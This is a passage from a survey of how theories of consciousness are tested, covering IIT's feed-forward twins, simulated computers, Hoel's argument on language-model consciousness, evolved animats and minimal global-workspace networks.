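In both systems, states K, L and M stay the same and state N changes to M. The AND/OR system has a Φ above zero, but Φ for the whole COPY/OR system is zero because its second unit sends nothing to the first.

Hanson and Walker find the feed-forward version by looking for preserved partitions. A partition divides the states into blocks, and it is preserved if all the states in a block move to the same block. Here K and L form one block, and M and N form the other. The first unit of the new system records only the block, with 0 for K and L and 1 for M and N. Because each block moves as a whole, this unit can update without information from the second. The second unit distinguishes the two states within each block, and its update depends only on its own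 state and the first unit's. In a larger system, they keep halving the blocks, and each new unit depends only on itself and the units before it.

The main example has three units: two XNOR gates, which switch on when their two inputs are the same, and one XOR gate. The gates influence one another in loops, and Φ is above zero in every state for which it can be calculated. In the feed-forward twin, one unit flips at every step, another never changes, and the last copies the one that never changes. Both systems have eight states and settle within one step into one of two cycles of two states each, so the original was computing very little.

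Not every machine has a feed-forward equivalent with the same number of units. For example, suppose a three-unit machine cycles through seven of its eight states. In a three-unit feed-forward version, the first unit could depend only on itself, so during the cycle it would either stay the same or alternate between 0 and 1. It could not alternate, because seven is odd and the unit would not be back at its starting value after seven steps. If it stayed the same, the other two units would have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven states.

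The Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees a feed-forward version of any finite automaton, but it may need more states. Hanson and Walker accept that some computations on three units require feedback. Their examples therefore show that the feedback IIT counts is sometimes unnecessary for the computation, which is enough for their argument.

The result also depends on the version of IIT. Hanson and Walker used version 3.0 and gave every part of the twin a Φ of zero. Under version 4.0, a unit that copies or flips itself is a complex on its own, so the three-unit twin would contain two separate, tiny experiences, but the whole would still have none.

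### Whether only the labels differ

Hanson and Walker conclude that each system differs mathematically from its twin only in which binary labels stand for which states. They compare this to saying the same sentence in two languages. They argue that a measure of consciousness should depend only on the pattern of transitions, whereas Φ also depends on the labels.

IIT's supporters answer that the labels describe physical parts. Two systems can pass through matching states as wholes while, as Albantakis puts it, "their components interact in very different ways". Suppose both two-unit systems are in state M and someone switches off the second unit in each. The AND/OR system goes from 0 1 to 0 0 and stays there, while the COPY/OR system goes from 1 1 to 1 0 and returns to 1 1 at the next step.

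The two systems therefore differ in more than their labels if the comparison includes interventions on single units. Hanson and Walker acknowledge that someone can define behaviour by its implementation in this way. They reply that nobody can test whether such a difference affects experience, and that a supporter of IIT has to assume that it does.

IIT's developers have published their own examples. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small coin-counting systems that have the same input–output function and equivalent dynamics as wholes. The first has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and the second has 3.64 ibits, although both have a φ of 2 ibits. The third has a φ of zero and splits into two smaller complexes. Albantakis and colleagues present these differences as a consequence of the theory, while their critics treat the same kind of result as an objection to it.

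*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) uses the example of an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. The tollbooth needs eight states, which three bits can encode. When Hanson and Walker assigned binary labels to the states at random, they got a circuit with feedback and a Φ above zero. With carefully chosen labels, they got a circuit with no feedback and a Φ of zero, though a driver could not tell the two apart. Ordinary binary counting is one labelling that avoids feedback. The lowest bit flips with every coin, the next flips only if the lowest is 1, and the highest flips only if both of the others are 1, so influence runs only from lower bits to higher ones.

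If researchers infer experience from what the tollbooth does, IIT must be wrong about one of the circuits. If they infer it from the binary states of the parts, the inference uses the same facts as IIT's predictions, so the two cannot conflict. Hanson and Walker accuse IIT's supporters of switching between these approaches by relying on sleep and verbal reports in the laboratory but setting such behaviour aside when someone presents a zombie. A supporter could reply that reports are good evidence in people because everyone already takes people to be conscious, and that there is no similar reason to trust a tollbooth's behaviour.

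### A computer that simulates four gates

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised 2025), Findlay, Marshall, Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues use two systems to argue against computational functionalism. One is a small network of simple on–off units, and the other is a basic stored-program computer that simulates it.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022), which applies IIT to free will, describes a system of four logic gates and a 117-gate computer that simulates it. Four gates have 16 possible states, so 64 bits are enough to record what each gate does next from every state. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, holds its working values in registers, and uses a clock to time its steps. Changing the program makes the same hardware simulate a different system.

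Under IIT, the four gates form a single complex with many distinctions and relations. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero, though parts of it, such as the clock and the memory registers, form small complexes. These complexes would be the same whatever system the computer simulated, so they cannot reflect what it is simulating.

Findlay and colleagues infer that a computer could simulate human behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in a human brain, without having a human experience. Supporters of IIT already expected this. *Consciousness* (2014) suggested that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many small complexes, because each component in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. It compared this to simulating a giant star, which does not bend space around the computer.

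Anyone can check that the computer reproduces the four gates' transitions, and the values of φ follow from the wiring and IIT's formulas. But the conclusion that the computer has no unified experience follows only if φ determines what has experience, as IIT claims. A functionalist can accept both results, reject that claim, and take the same values as evidence that φ measures something else.

Extending the result from 117 gates to a full brain simulation is also an inference, since nobody has calculated φ for a brain or a modern processor. *Only what exists can cause* holds that the size of either system makes no difference, but sets aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, which imitate the brain's structure in hardware. Under IIT, a machine with the same physical connections as a brain could give a different result from an ordinary computer running a detailed simulation.

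*From cacophony to hierarchy* separates three claims that computational functionalists rely on when they argue that a machine could have a mind. A computer must be able to simulate the brain in principle, it must be able to do so on hardware that someone could build, and the simulation must preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. The toy computer clearly meets the first two conditions for its four gates. Whether it meets the third depends on whether the relevant organisation lies in the pattern of computation or in the physical connections.

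Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, challenges IIT's conclusion about computers with variations on a familiar thought experiment. Surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did, so his behaviour never changes. If the finished system has no experience, his experience must have faded or vanished while he went on describing it as before. This seems hard to believe, but it cannot refute IIT, because the man would give the same reports whatever happened to his experience. Shanahan recommends waiting until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious, and he neither rejects IIT outright nor champions functionalism.

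### Relying on first-person experience

Albantakis objects that the unfolding argument ignores healthy adults' ability to check their own reports. A woman who says she sees a red light can compare her words with her experience. A feed-forward twin that produces the same words cannot make this comparison if it has no experience. If researchers test IIT on healthy adults first, as Albantakis proposes, the twin's reports do not count as evidence against the theory.

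Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues, Niccolò Negro and Marius Usher have also challenged the argument. Between them, its critics raise practical, methodological and philosophical objections.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that scientists can study experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them, and that a person's certainty about her own experience is not a measurement anyone else can use. They also deny that a theory can treat anything as established independently of data.

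They also argue that IIT undermines itself. If two systems can give the same reports while only one has an experience, then experience has no effect on reports, and people's descriptions of their own experience would be unreliable. But IIT's starting assumptions come from such descriptions, so accepting the theory would remove the reason for accepting it.

IIT's supporters dispute the claim that experience has no effects. According to *Only what exists can cause*, when a person raises a hand to ask a question, a conscious decision causes the movement, though a burst of activity in the spinal cord during deep sleep could produce the same movement without one. Similarly, a person's experience could cause her report even if some other system could produce the same words by another route. The possibility of that other route does not make her report unreliable.

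Albantakis's reply has limits, because people can identify a stopped clock by looking at another clock, but each person can check reports only against her own experience. That experience may give her good reason to think that she is not a zombie, and it can help her judge what a theory implies about her, but it does not tell her whether a system with different wiring is conscious. The reply therefore weakens the claim that twins have already falsified IIT, but it does not provide a way to test IIT's implications for them.

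### A functionalism that looks inside the system

Some functionalists also think that inputs and outputs are not enough. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that someone who looked only at their behaviour would wrongly conclude that they felt no pain.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, develop a version of functionalism that includes internal mechanisms. In earlier work they had defined a system's functional states by its complete future behaviour. If b(x, w) is the output that a system starting in state x gives after a sequence of inputs w, then

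x and y are the same functional state if b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every w

In the parity example, a system that has received 1 and then 0 is in the same functional state as one that has received 0 and then 1, because no later input will make their answers differ. This definition does not depend on how an observer labels the states. But under it, a recurrent system, an unfolded system and a large enough lookup table are equivalent whenever their complete behaviour matches.

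Kanai and Ma now consider this definition incomplete. They would also ask how changing each relevant internal part affects the others. In the parity example, switching the looped unit after the second input changes the final answer, but switching the first unit of the chain at that point has no effect because it has already passed on its result. The systems give the same answers to the same inputs but respond differently to interventions, so a functionalist who accepts the expanded definition can treat them as different.

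Kanai and Ma use the same idea to distinguish simulating a system from having its organisation. A climate model simulates a storm because people interpret its numbers as temperatures and wind speeds. A machine implements a computation only if its physical states follow the computation's transitions across different inputs and disturbances. They also require that these states be real distinctions within the machine that affect what it does, rather than groupings invented by an observer.

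Their main result is that if consciousness depends on this internal causal and computational organisation, then any system with the same organisation has the same relevant properties, even if people call it a simulation. They do not claim that every simulation is conscious or that any existing computer has the right organisation. Someone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to identify what it lacks.

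Findlay and colleagues identify integrated causal power among the computer's physical units. A functionalist might reply that changing the stored value for P would change the later values of Q, R and S much as it does in the original. In the computer, though, that influence passes through memory and control circuits that also serve every other part of the simulation. The two sides can agree on how the machine works and still disagree about whether this indirect influence preserves the organisation that matters for consciousness. Kanai and Ma leave the choice of relevant interventions partly to each theory of consciousness, so their framework does not settle the disagreement.

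Kanai and Ma's functionalism includes internal mechanisms, so it also loses the exemption that Doerig and colleagues gave to functionalist theories. On this view, two systems can give identical reports and still differ in whether they are conscious. Kanai and Ma therefore don't have to treat a lookup table as equivalent to a brain, but they need evidence beyond reports to show that such a difference exists.

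### Applying the argument to language models

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026, first released in December 2025), Erik Hoel applies his and Kleiner's dilemma to large language models. He argues that no falsifiable, non-trivial theory could imply that present language models are conscious. He calls a theory trivial if its predictions can never differ from what an experimenter would infer from behaviour.

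A basic language model's weights do not change while people use it, so it computes a fixed function from a text to probabilities for the next piece of text. In principle, a lookup table could give the same outputs. If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table is not, the substitution argument falsifies the theory, because the two behave the same way. If it implies that both are conscious, Hoel argues, its predictions depend only on inputs and outputs, which makes the theory trivial. He concludes that language models are not conscious.

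Hoel extends this reasoning from hardware to software. One program can compute parity by flipping a bit whenever it receives a 1, and another by adding up the inputs and checking whether the total is odd. Every computable function also has a shortest program, even if nobody knows how to find it. Hoel argues that a theory about what programs do must either treat the shortest program differently from the actual one, and so reach different conclusions about two programs that behave the same, or treat them alike, and so make the actual program irrelevant. A higher-order theory, for example, would have trouble if the shortest program contained no representations of the system's own states.

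A theory that depends only on inputs and outputs may not be trivial, because two judgements based on the same data can disagree. For example, a theory that anything able to multiply is conscious would depend only on behaviour, but it would conflict with the ordinary inference that a pocket calculator is not conscious. That theory is falsifiable and probably false. Hoel's argument works better against theories that restate the experimenter's inference, such as the view that whatever acts conscious is conscious.

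The lookup table is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text units, a table covering every text of 100 units would need about 10^470 entries. Hoel's argument requires only that such a table be possible, but the behaviour of a hypothetical table is harder to treat as experimental evidence. He argues that language models are still much closer to systems of this kind than human brains are.

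Hoel thinks people can escape the dilemma because they keep learning. He cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed feed-forward network cannot be a universal substitute for a recurrent network that changes as it learns. He proposes that a theory of consciousness based on continual learning would avoid both falsification and triviality, and that a language model able to learn continually might fall outside his disproof. But a larger table, of the kind Kanai and Ma describe, could list a response for every possible history of inputs, so its responses would reflect everything a system might have learned from them. A defender of Hoel's proposal has to explain why such a table would not also be a substitute for a learning system.

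Even if no testable theory could count a language model as conscious, the model might still have experience, unless the truth about consciousness must be testable. Hoel assumes that a robust scientific theory of consciousness exists. Someone who thinks some facts about experience may be untestable could accept the rest of his argument and conclude only that science cannot show a language model to be conscious.

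## Simulated creatures that evolve in small worlds

Researchers can also let a network's wiring evolve in simulation, then measure the results to learn when evolution produces networks with a high Φ. They call the resulting creatures animats. An animat has sensors that respond to its surroundings, motors that move it, and hidden units in between that can store and combine information. Each unit is either on or off. The researchers decide how many units an animat can have and what counts as success.

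### One generation

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) evolved animats to play a game similar to Tetris. Blocks of different sizes fall one at a time, drifting left or right, through a world 16 squares wide and 36 high. A block that leaves on one side reappears on the other. The animat sits at the bottom and has to catch some sizes and avoid others. It is three squares wide, with a sensor at each end and a blind spot in the middle. Besides the two sensors, its network has up to four hidden units and two motors.

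Each run starts with 100 animats that have no connections at all. Every generation then goes through the same steps:

1. A program reads each animat's genome, a list of at least 1,000 numbers between 0 and 255. Some stretches of the list act as genes. Each gene describes a logic gate, including which units it reads and which units it sets.
2. Each animat plays 128 rounds, which cover every starting position, direction and size of block. Its fitness is the percentage of rounds in which it correctly catches or avoids the block.
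3. The program draws 100 parents at random, with chances proportional to 1.02ⁿ, where n is the number of successful rounds. An animat with 100 successes is therefore twice as likely to be drawn as one with 65.
4. The program copies the parents' genomes with errors. Each number has a 0.5% chance of being replaced by a random one. There is also a 2% chance that a longer stretch disappears and a 5% chance that one is duplicated.

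The 100 copies become the next generation. After 60,000 generations, the researchers pick one animat, trace its ancestors back to the start, and calculate Φ every 512 generations. The wiring depends on selection, and existing networks break down within 1,000 generations when the program picks parents regardless of fitness.

### Remembering the way through a maze

*Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which animats with six sensors, four hidden units and two motors moved through a maze. The maze was a series of walls, each with one doorway. In a doorway, an animat received a signal that showed whether the next doorway was to the right. The signal vanished when the animat moved on, so only an animat with some memory could use it.

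The researchers ran the experiment 64 times, with 300 animats and 50,000 generations in each run. In the most successful run, memory evolved around generation 15,000, when a hidden unit in one animat began to hold the signal until the animat reached the next wall. That animat's descendants reached 88% of the maximum score, compared with 93% for a hand-written controller. In another run, the animats evolved a different strategy. They acted as if the next doorway would not be on the right unless the signal showed that it was.

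Runs that ended with fitter animats also tended to end with a higher Φ. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the runs had the same order on both measures. The correlation between fitness and the total information that a network carried from one step to the next was 0.34.

The correlation of 0.94 is weak evidence about Φ as IIT now defines it, because Edlund and colleagues used an older definition. They calculated Φ only from the states that an animat passed through as it moved, not from the network's full transition table. The most integrated set of units usually consisted of sensors and motors, and only occasionally included the memory unit. Later versions of the definition exclude any sensor that receives no input from the other units.

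*The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, a follow-up that also used mazes, makes the more limited claim that fitter animats needed a higher minimum level of complexity. An animat with a high Φ could exceed that minimum and still perform badly.

### Harder tasks and missing sensors

Albantakis and colleagues used version 3.0 of IIT for the falling blocks. In that version, Φ measures how much a network's whole structure of causes and effects changes under the least damaging cut, so the values are not comparable with those from version 4.0. A unit that feeds back only to itself does not count as integrated, so a modular network, which has no loops between different units, has a Φ of zero.

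The researchers compared four tasks, with 50 runs of each. The table shows the correlation between Φ and fitness over the generations of a single run, averaged over the runs.

| Task | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Average final fitness | Runs that ended with perfect fitness | Best fitness with Φ = 0 | Correlation of Φ with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 | 100% | 0.11 |
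| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 | 96.1% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 | 89.8% | 0.50 |

In Task 1, only the larger block can turn on both sensors at once, so an animat can sometimes identify that block immediately. The animat needs memory mainly to work out which way a block is moving. In Task 4, every block can turn on both sensors, and the animat has to combine at least three steps of input to tell the sizes apart.

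Average Φ was higher in Task 4 than in Task 1, even though the animats were less successful. In all eight Task 4 runs that ended above 90% fitness, the animats had loops between their hidden units.

The researchers then repeated Task 1 with one sensor disabled. The animats had to rely more on memory, and their Φ rose to about the level in Task 4. Disabling a motor also raised Φ, because an animat that can move in only one direction has to plan its movements over several steps. These experiments are more informative than the comparison between tasks, since the blocks stayed the same and only the animat's abilities changed.

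A network can have memory without being integrated. Seven of the 13 animats that performed Task 1 perfectly were modular and stored information in two hidden units, each of which fed back to itself. The other six used loops between units. So although the researchers built in the shortage of units and sensors, they found by experiment that evolution favoured integrated networks more strongly as the tasks required more memory.

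### Groups and extra sensors

Other animats can also make an environment more demanding. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020) placed up to 72 identical copies of an animat in a world of two rooms joined by a gate. An animat could earn up to four points by passing through the gate and lost 0.075 points for each collision. The standard animat had one sensor for walls, one for other animats, and four memory units. Each set-up had 30 runs of 10,000 generations.

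Average Φ was highest when animats evolved in groups of 36 or in groups whose size kept changing. It was significantly lower in animats that evolved alone and never had to avoid other animats. This fits the idea that demanding environments favour integration, but most of the differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. Individual animats also varied widely: of two that evolved in groups of changing size, one scored 3.1 points with a Φ of zero and the other scored 2.9 with a Φ of 7.77.

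Fischer and colleagues also evolved animats with six sensors on three sides. These scored higher than the standard animats, and they also did better when the group size changed and in most rooms with rearranged walls. Yet most had a Φ of zero. With more information available from outside, they had less need to remember and combine it.

### Integration and surprisal

Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, used the falling blocks to compare IIT with the free energy principle. According to this principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, living things behave as if they were trying to avoid surprising sensory input. The surprisal of an input is

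surprisal = −ln P

where P is the probability of the input given what the creature expects. An input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of about 3.

Animats have no explicit expectations, so Olesen and colleagues estimated P from how often perfectly successful animats received the same input at the same point in the same kind of round. Albantakis cites the study as a first attempt at using toy models to relate theories of consciousness to each other.

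Over the generations, fitness and Φ rose while surprisal fell. The fall in surprisal is partly built into the measure, which uses the most successful animats to define which inputs count as unsurprising. Within single rounds, Φ and surprisal had no consistent relationship. In the harder task, they rose and fell together in 5,611 rounds, moved in opposite directions in 4,489, and were nearly unrelated in 1,532.

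Both quantities often changed when an animat first detected the block. Olesen and colleagues regard this as initial evidence that a change in sensation goes with a change in experience, if both theories are right. But Φ depends on the network's current state, and new input changes that state, so some connection between new input and changes in Φ is likely even if neither theory is true.

The study also repeated two tasks from 2014, the easy Task 1 with 50 runs and the hard Task 4 with 100. Fitness and Φ were higher than in 2014 in both tasks, probably because the simulation software had improved, and the difference in Φ between the tasks was smaller. The hard task had a higher median Φ (0.18, compared with 0.09 in the easy task), but its top quarter of values started lower (at 0.56, compared with 0.69). The clearest difference was in how many runs ended with no integration, which was 10 of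 50 in the easy task and 6 of 100 in the hard one.

### An explanation of why consciousness evolved

IIT takes no position on what experience is for, but its supporters have used animats to explain why it evolved. *Consciousness* argues that an integrated network can perform more functions with the same number of units and connections. Natural selection should therefore favour a high Φ when units and connections are limited and the environment is complicated. If Φ measures consciousness, animals would have become more conscious as they became better at dealing with complicated environments. This would explain why consciousness and intelligence seem to go together in animals.

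Only the step from Φ to consciousness requires IIT to be true, and Albantakis and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on IIT's truth. A supporter of global workspace theory can accept that tasks requiring memory favour loops and still deny that the loops produce experience. In Task 1, 13 animats handled every block correctly, and under the version of IIT the researchers used, six of them had a small amount of experience and seven had none.

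The explanation also depends on the limited number of units in each network. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a modular network could solve any task with enough units and time, much as a chain can compute parity with one unit for each input. Fischer and colleagues tested animats with eight memory units, which performed no better than those with four. That experiment could have shown whether evolution uses spare units to avoid loops, but the networks were too large for anyone to calculate their Φ. The animats with extra sensors provide the closest test, and most of them evolved without integration.

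Real brains have limited space and energy. The animats are consistent with IIT's account of how brains evolved under those limits, but equally consistent with Doerig and colleagues' suggestion that integration merely accompanies efficient processing.

The animats also provide limited evidence about intelligence. Most of them evolved to do one task, and in the group experiments the animats that coped best with changed conditions usually had a Φ of zero. An animal with sharp senses might need less integration than one that has to remember more. To test the explanation in animals, researchers would have to separate the effects of memory, senses and brain size. They also cannot calculate Φ for any animal's brain.

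### A plan to look for a shared self-model

Animats evolve to do a task that researchers set, and most experiments measure their networks one at a time. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) proposes studying many small networks that communicate. The hypothesis, a form of functionalism, holds that consciousness can arise in computational systems capable of second-order perception, roughly the ability to perceive their own perceiving.

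The planned model has two layers. The lower layer is a cellular automaton, which serves as the physical world. Its rules are simple, but nobody can generally predict its long-term behaviour without running it step by step. Some local patterns are more predictable, and small neural networks in the upper layer learn to predict them. Each network observes only part of the automaton, and the networks exchange imperfect messages about their predictions.

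Fitz suggests that this exchange could lead the networks to form a shared model of their world that also represents the group itself. Fitz holds that consciousness arises from this communication, not from prediction by any single network. The paper sets out a long-term research plan and reports no experiment.

The design could lead to a discovery, because no individual network starts out with a model of the whole group. But if the training rewards networks for agreeing, their agreement would be unsurprising. Researchers would need to show that the shared model represents both the networks and the automaton, and that it fails to form when the networks cannot communicate. Even then, a skeptic could accept that the group had a model of itself and deny that it was conscious, since the link between self-modeling and consciousness is part of the hypothesis.

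## The smallest possible global workspace

Four neurons are enough to build a simple global workspace, so supporters of global workspace theory (GWT) have to decide whether four neurons could be conscious. GWT's supporters have been building computer models of the workspace since the 1990s, but mainly to explain how people perform difficult tasks and why they sometimes miss things in plain sight.

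### A network that learns to name colours

In the Stroop task, people who see the word "red" in green ink take longer to name the ink color than to read the word. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) simulates the task with a small network.

The specialised processors are four units for colour words, four for ink colours and four for the names the network can give as answers. The word units connect more strongly to the name units than the ink units do, because people read more often than they name colours. A separate group of workspace units has random, patchy connections to and from the processors, and the workspace units also excite one another. Each unit in the network represents about 100 neurons.

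The workspace controls a processor by multiplying its input:

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−input × F))

F is 1 if the workspace sends nothing, rises towards 2 if it amplifies the processor, and falls towards 0 if it suppresses it. Suppose the ink provides an input of 1 and the word an input of 2. With F at 1 for both, their processors' activities are 0.73 and 0.88, so the network reads the word aloud. If the workspace raises F to nearly 2 for the ink and lowers it to nearly 0 for the word, the activities become about 0.88 and 0.50, and the network names the ink.

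A vigilance signal determines how active the workspace is. Vigilance falls by a tenth of its value after each correct answer and moves halfway to its maximum of 1 after each mistake. For example, a level of 0.2 rises to 0.6 after an error and falls to 0.54 after the next correct answer. Errors also weaken the connections among the workspace units that were active, which makes the network switch to a different pattern.

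In a run of 200 trials, the network began with an easy task it could do without the workspace. After trial 20, the researchers switched to naming the ink color of words that spelled a different color. The network kept reading the words, vigilance rose, and the workspace suddenly became active in one pattern after another. After about 30 trials, it settled on a pattern that amplified the ink color and suppressed the word. For a while, any lapse in workspace activity led to an error. With practice, the direct connections from ink color to name grew stronger until the network no longer needed the workspace.

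Dehaene and colleagues built the conflict between word and ink into the model, along with the effect of errors, but not the solution. Networks with different random connections all found a similar solution, usually within 5 to 50 trials. The random connections helped because they made it likely that some combination of workspace units would work.

The simulation implies that brain areas rich in workspace neurons should be quiet during routine tasks, become active when a task is new, recover sharply after an error, and stay active while a person holds back an answer. Dehaene and colleagues point out that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate behave this way. Most of their evidence came from brain-imaging studies that others had already published, so it supports the model less strongly than a successful prediction would.

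### Ignition and missed targets

In the 1998 model, workspace activity starts suddenly, and only one pattern can be active at a time. Researchers later called the sudden onset "ignition". It occurs because workspace neurons excite one another, so a strong enough signal grows while a weak one dies away.

In 2003 Dehaene's group used a more detailed simulation to explain the attentional blink. When people look for two targets in a rapid series of images, they often miss the second if it comes within about 400 milliseconds of the first. In the simulation, the second target still activates sensory areas, but it can't ignite the workspace while the first target occupies it. Dehaene (2026) notes in a lecture that the blink requires only that people consciously perceive the first target, even if they don't have to do anything with it. This suggests that the bottleneck lies in perception and not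 in preparing a response.

The simulation also implied that people should either see the second target or miss it, with few cases in between, and the group confirmed this in volunteers. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) reports a related experiment in which a flashed image was followed by a second image that masked it. People failed to see the first image unless the gap between them exceeded about 50 milliseconds. Ignition would produce a sharp threshold like this, but other theories that rely on loops in the brain, such as Lamme's recurrent processing theory, can also explain it.

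Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, found that spontaneous activity could also ignite their simulated network and then block signals from outside. They relate this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a mental task fail to notice something obvious, such as a person in a gorilla suit.

The experimental evidence for ignition is mixed. The Cogitate consortium generally did not find it when a picture disappeared. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, which defends the theory, replies that the same data show ignition 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appears, however long it stays on the screen.

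None of these results implies that the simulations are conscious. Dehaene and colleagues wrote in 1998 that their model was not "an exhaustive description" of a conscious workspace and said it lacked, among other things, a representation of the self. *Apophatic science* nevertheless attributes to Dehaene the view that the Stroop network is conscious, citing his later statement that "conscious" means whichever representation wins access to the workspace. That statement identifies which of a person's representations are conscious. To conclude that the network is conscious, he would also have to believe that winning access is enough in any system, and the 1998 disclaimer suggests that he did not believe this then.

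### A workspace with four neurons

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) claimed that for every current model of consciousness there is a tiny network that has the model's key features but that nobody would want to call conscious. If loops are enough for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other are conscious. If consciousness requires a competition that settles into a stable state, seven neurons are enough: three that compete, three that supply their inputs and one that controls vigilance.

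Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, applied the argument to GWT, suggesting a network of two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace. They did not specify the wiring, but two workspace neurons are enough. Peripheral neurons P and Q send their signals to workspace neurons U and V respectively, and both U and V send their output back to P and Q. At each step, a workspace neuron takes its incoming signal, adds 1 if it was on at the previous step, and subtracts 1 if the other workspace neuron was on. It turns on, or stays on, if the total is at least 0.6.

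| Step | Signal from P | Signal from Q | Total for U | Total for V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | U switches on |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | U stays on and V stays off |

Only P's signal is strong enough to enter the workspace, and both peripheral neurons then receive the result. At step 2, U stays on without any input and keeps Q out, even though Q's signal is now as strong as P's was. The network therefore has competition, broadcast, self-sustaining activity and a crude attentional blink.

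If these features are sufficient for consciousness, the four neurons are conscious. Supporters of GWT usually deny that such a network is conscious, which implies that the features are not sufficient and the theory needs another condition. They could say that GWT gives only necessary conditions, but they would then need to explain how much of consciousness it accounts for and what else is required.

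Like Aaronson's objection to IIT, the argument relies on a judgement that nobody can check, in this case that four neurons have no experience. It is still a serious problem for supporters of GWT who share that judgement, as most seem to.

### Adding a condition

Requiring more neurons is the most obvious response, but it does not solve the problem. Herzog and colleagues imagine a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. There is no clear reason why this row should be closer to consciousness than a row of three. Requiring complexity does not solve the problem either, at least on the measure Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998, because nine neurons in three loosely connected clusters can score highly on it.

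A supporter might do better to derive a minimum size from the theory. If ignition in noisy neurons requires many of them, as a sharp transition in the Ising model requires many spins, the size requirement would follow from the mechanism instead of being arbitrary. But U and V also switch abruptly, because each is an idealised on–off unit, so the supporter would have to explain why abrupt switching matters only when it comes from many units acting together. Naccache (2020), who has worked on the neuronal version of GWT since 2001, also maintains that this version can answer the small-network argument.

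Requiring a biological system would exclude computer simulations, but the argument would still apply because someone could in principle wire up four living neurons in the same way. If a supporter instead requires a particular structure, such as the thalamus, Doerig and colleagues raise what they call the other systems argument. An animal without a thalamus might have something else that does the same job, and the theory would have to state what that job is. They illustrate the problem with a brain scan of a man who lives a normal life despite greatly reduced brain volume. Explanations that rely on typical human anatomy are hard to apply to him.

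Another option is to require richer abilities, as Michel and Lau do for a higher-order theory in *Higher-order theories do just fine*. On their view, a conscious system must distinguish perceptions from self-generated activity and meaningful signals from noise, then pass the results to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. They doubt that a small network could do all this.

These requirements are less arbitrary than a minimum size because they explain what the higher-order mechanism is for. A supporter of GWT could similarly require the five kinds of processor that Dehaene and colleagues connected to the workspace in 1998, for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. The four-neuron network lacks most of these. Critics would then ask how simple a memory or an evaluation can be, and Herzog and colleagues have already argued that adding a few cells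 can give a network a form of attention. The added abilities might also explain more about consciousness than the workspace does.

### Restricting the theory to people, or accepting the result

GWT's supporters can avoid having to call the small network conscious by limiting their claims to humans. Albantakis describes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between a cautious and an ambitious reading of the theory. On the cautious reading, a global broadcast network in a healthy adult human is sufficient for consciousness, while on the ambitious one, specialised modules that compete for a workspace and receive its broadcasts are evidence of consciousness in any system.

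The cautious reading has strong support because healthy adults can report what they experience. But in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch points out that no other animal has a full human broadcast network, and that GWT does not specify how much of it an animal could lack and still be conscious. He calls this the dilemma of demandingness. A strict condition is well supported but cannot settle disputes about animals, while a looser one could settle them but has less evidence. The cautious reading therefore avoids calling four neurons conscious, but leaves open whether bees, octopuses and machines are.

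The remaining option is to accept that the small network is conscious, as Tononi does for grids of logic gates. This would be harder for a supporter of GWT than for a supporter of IIT, because small workspaces may also exist inside larger ones, and GWT has no equivalent of IIT's rule for choosing among overlapping systems. Doerig and colleagues estimate that a human brain contains billions of subsystems with a workspace structure, and suggest that the immune system may have one too. Someone who accepts that the four neurons are conscious must therefore either add a rule like IIT's or accept that each person's head contains a vast number of separate experiences.

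Commentators on the 2020 paper disputed several of its criteria. *Comparing theories of consciousness* reports that some thought Doerig and colleagues had considered only functionalist approaches. This complaint matters less for GWT than for IIT, because most of GWT's supporters are functionalists.

The ambitious reading also requires a way to recognise a workspace. Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), whom Albantakis quotes, argue that neuroscientists understand the concept well enough among themselves, but that finding a workspace in an arbitrary physical system requires a more precise mathematical definition. In the four-neuron network, for example, it is unclear whether a single neuron counts as a specialised module, or whether sending a signal to two neurons counts as global broadcast.

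### The Conscious Turing Machine

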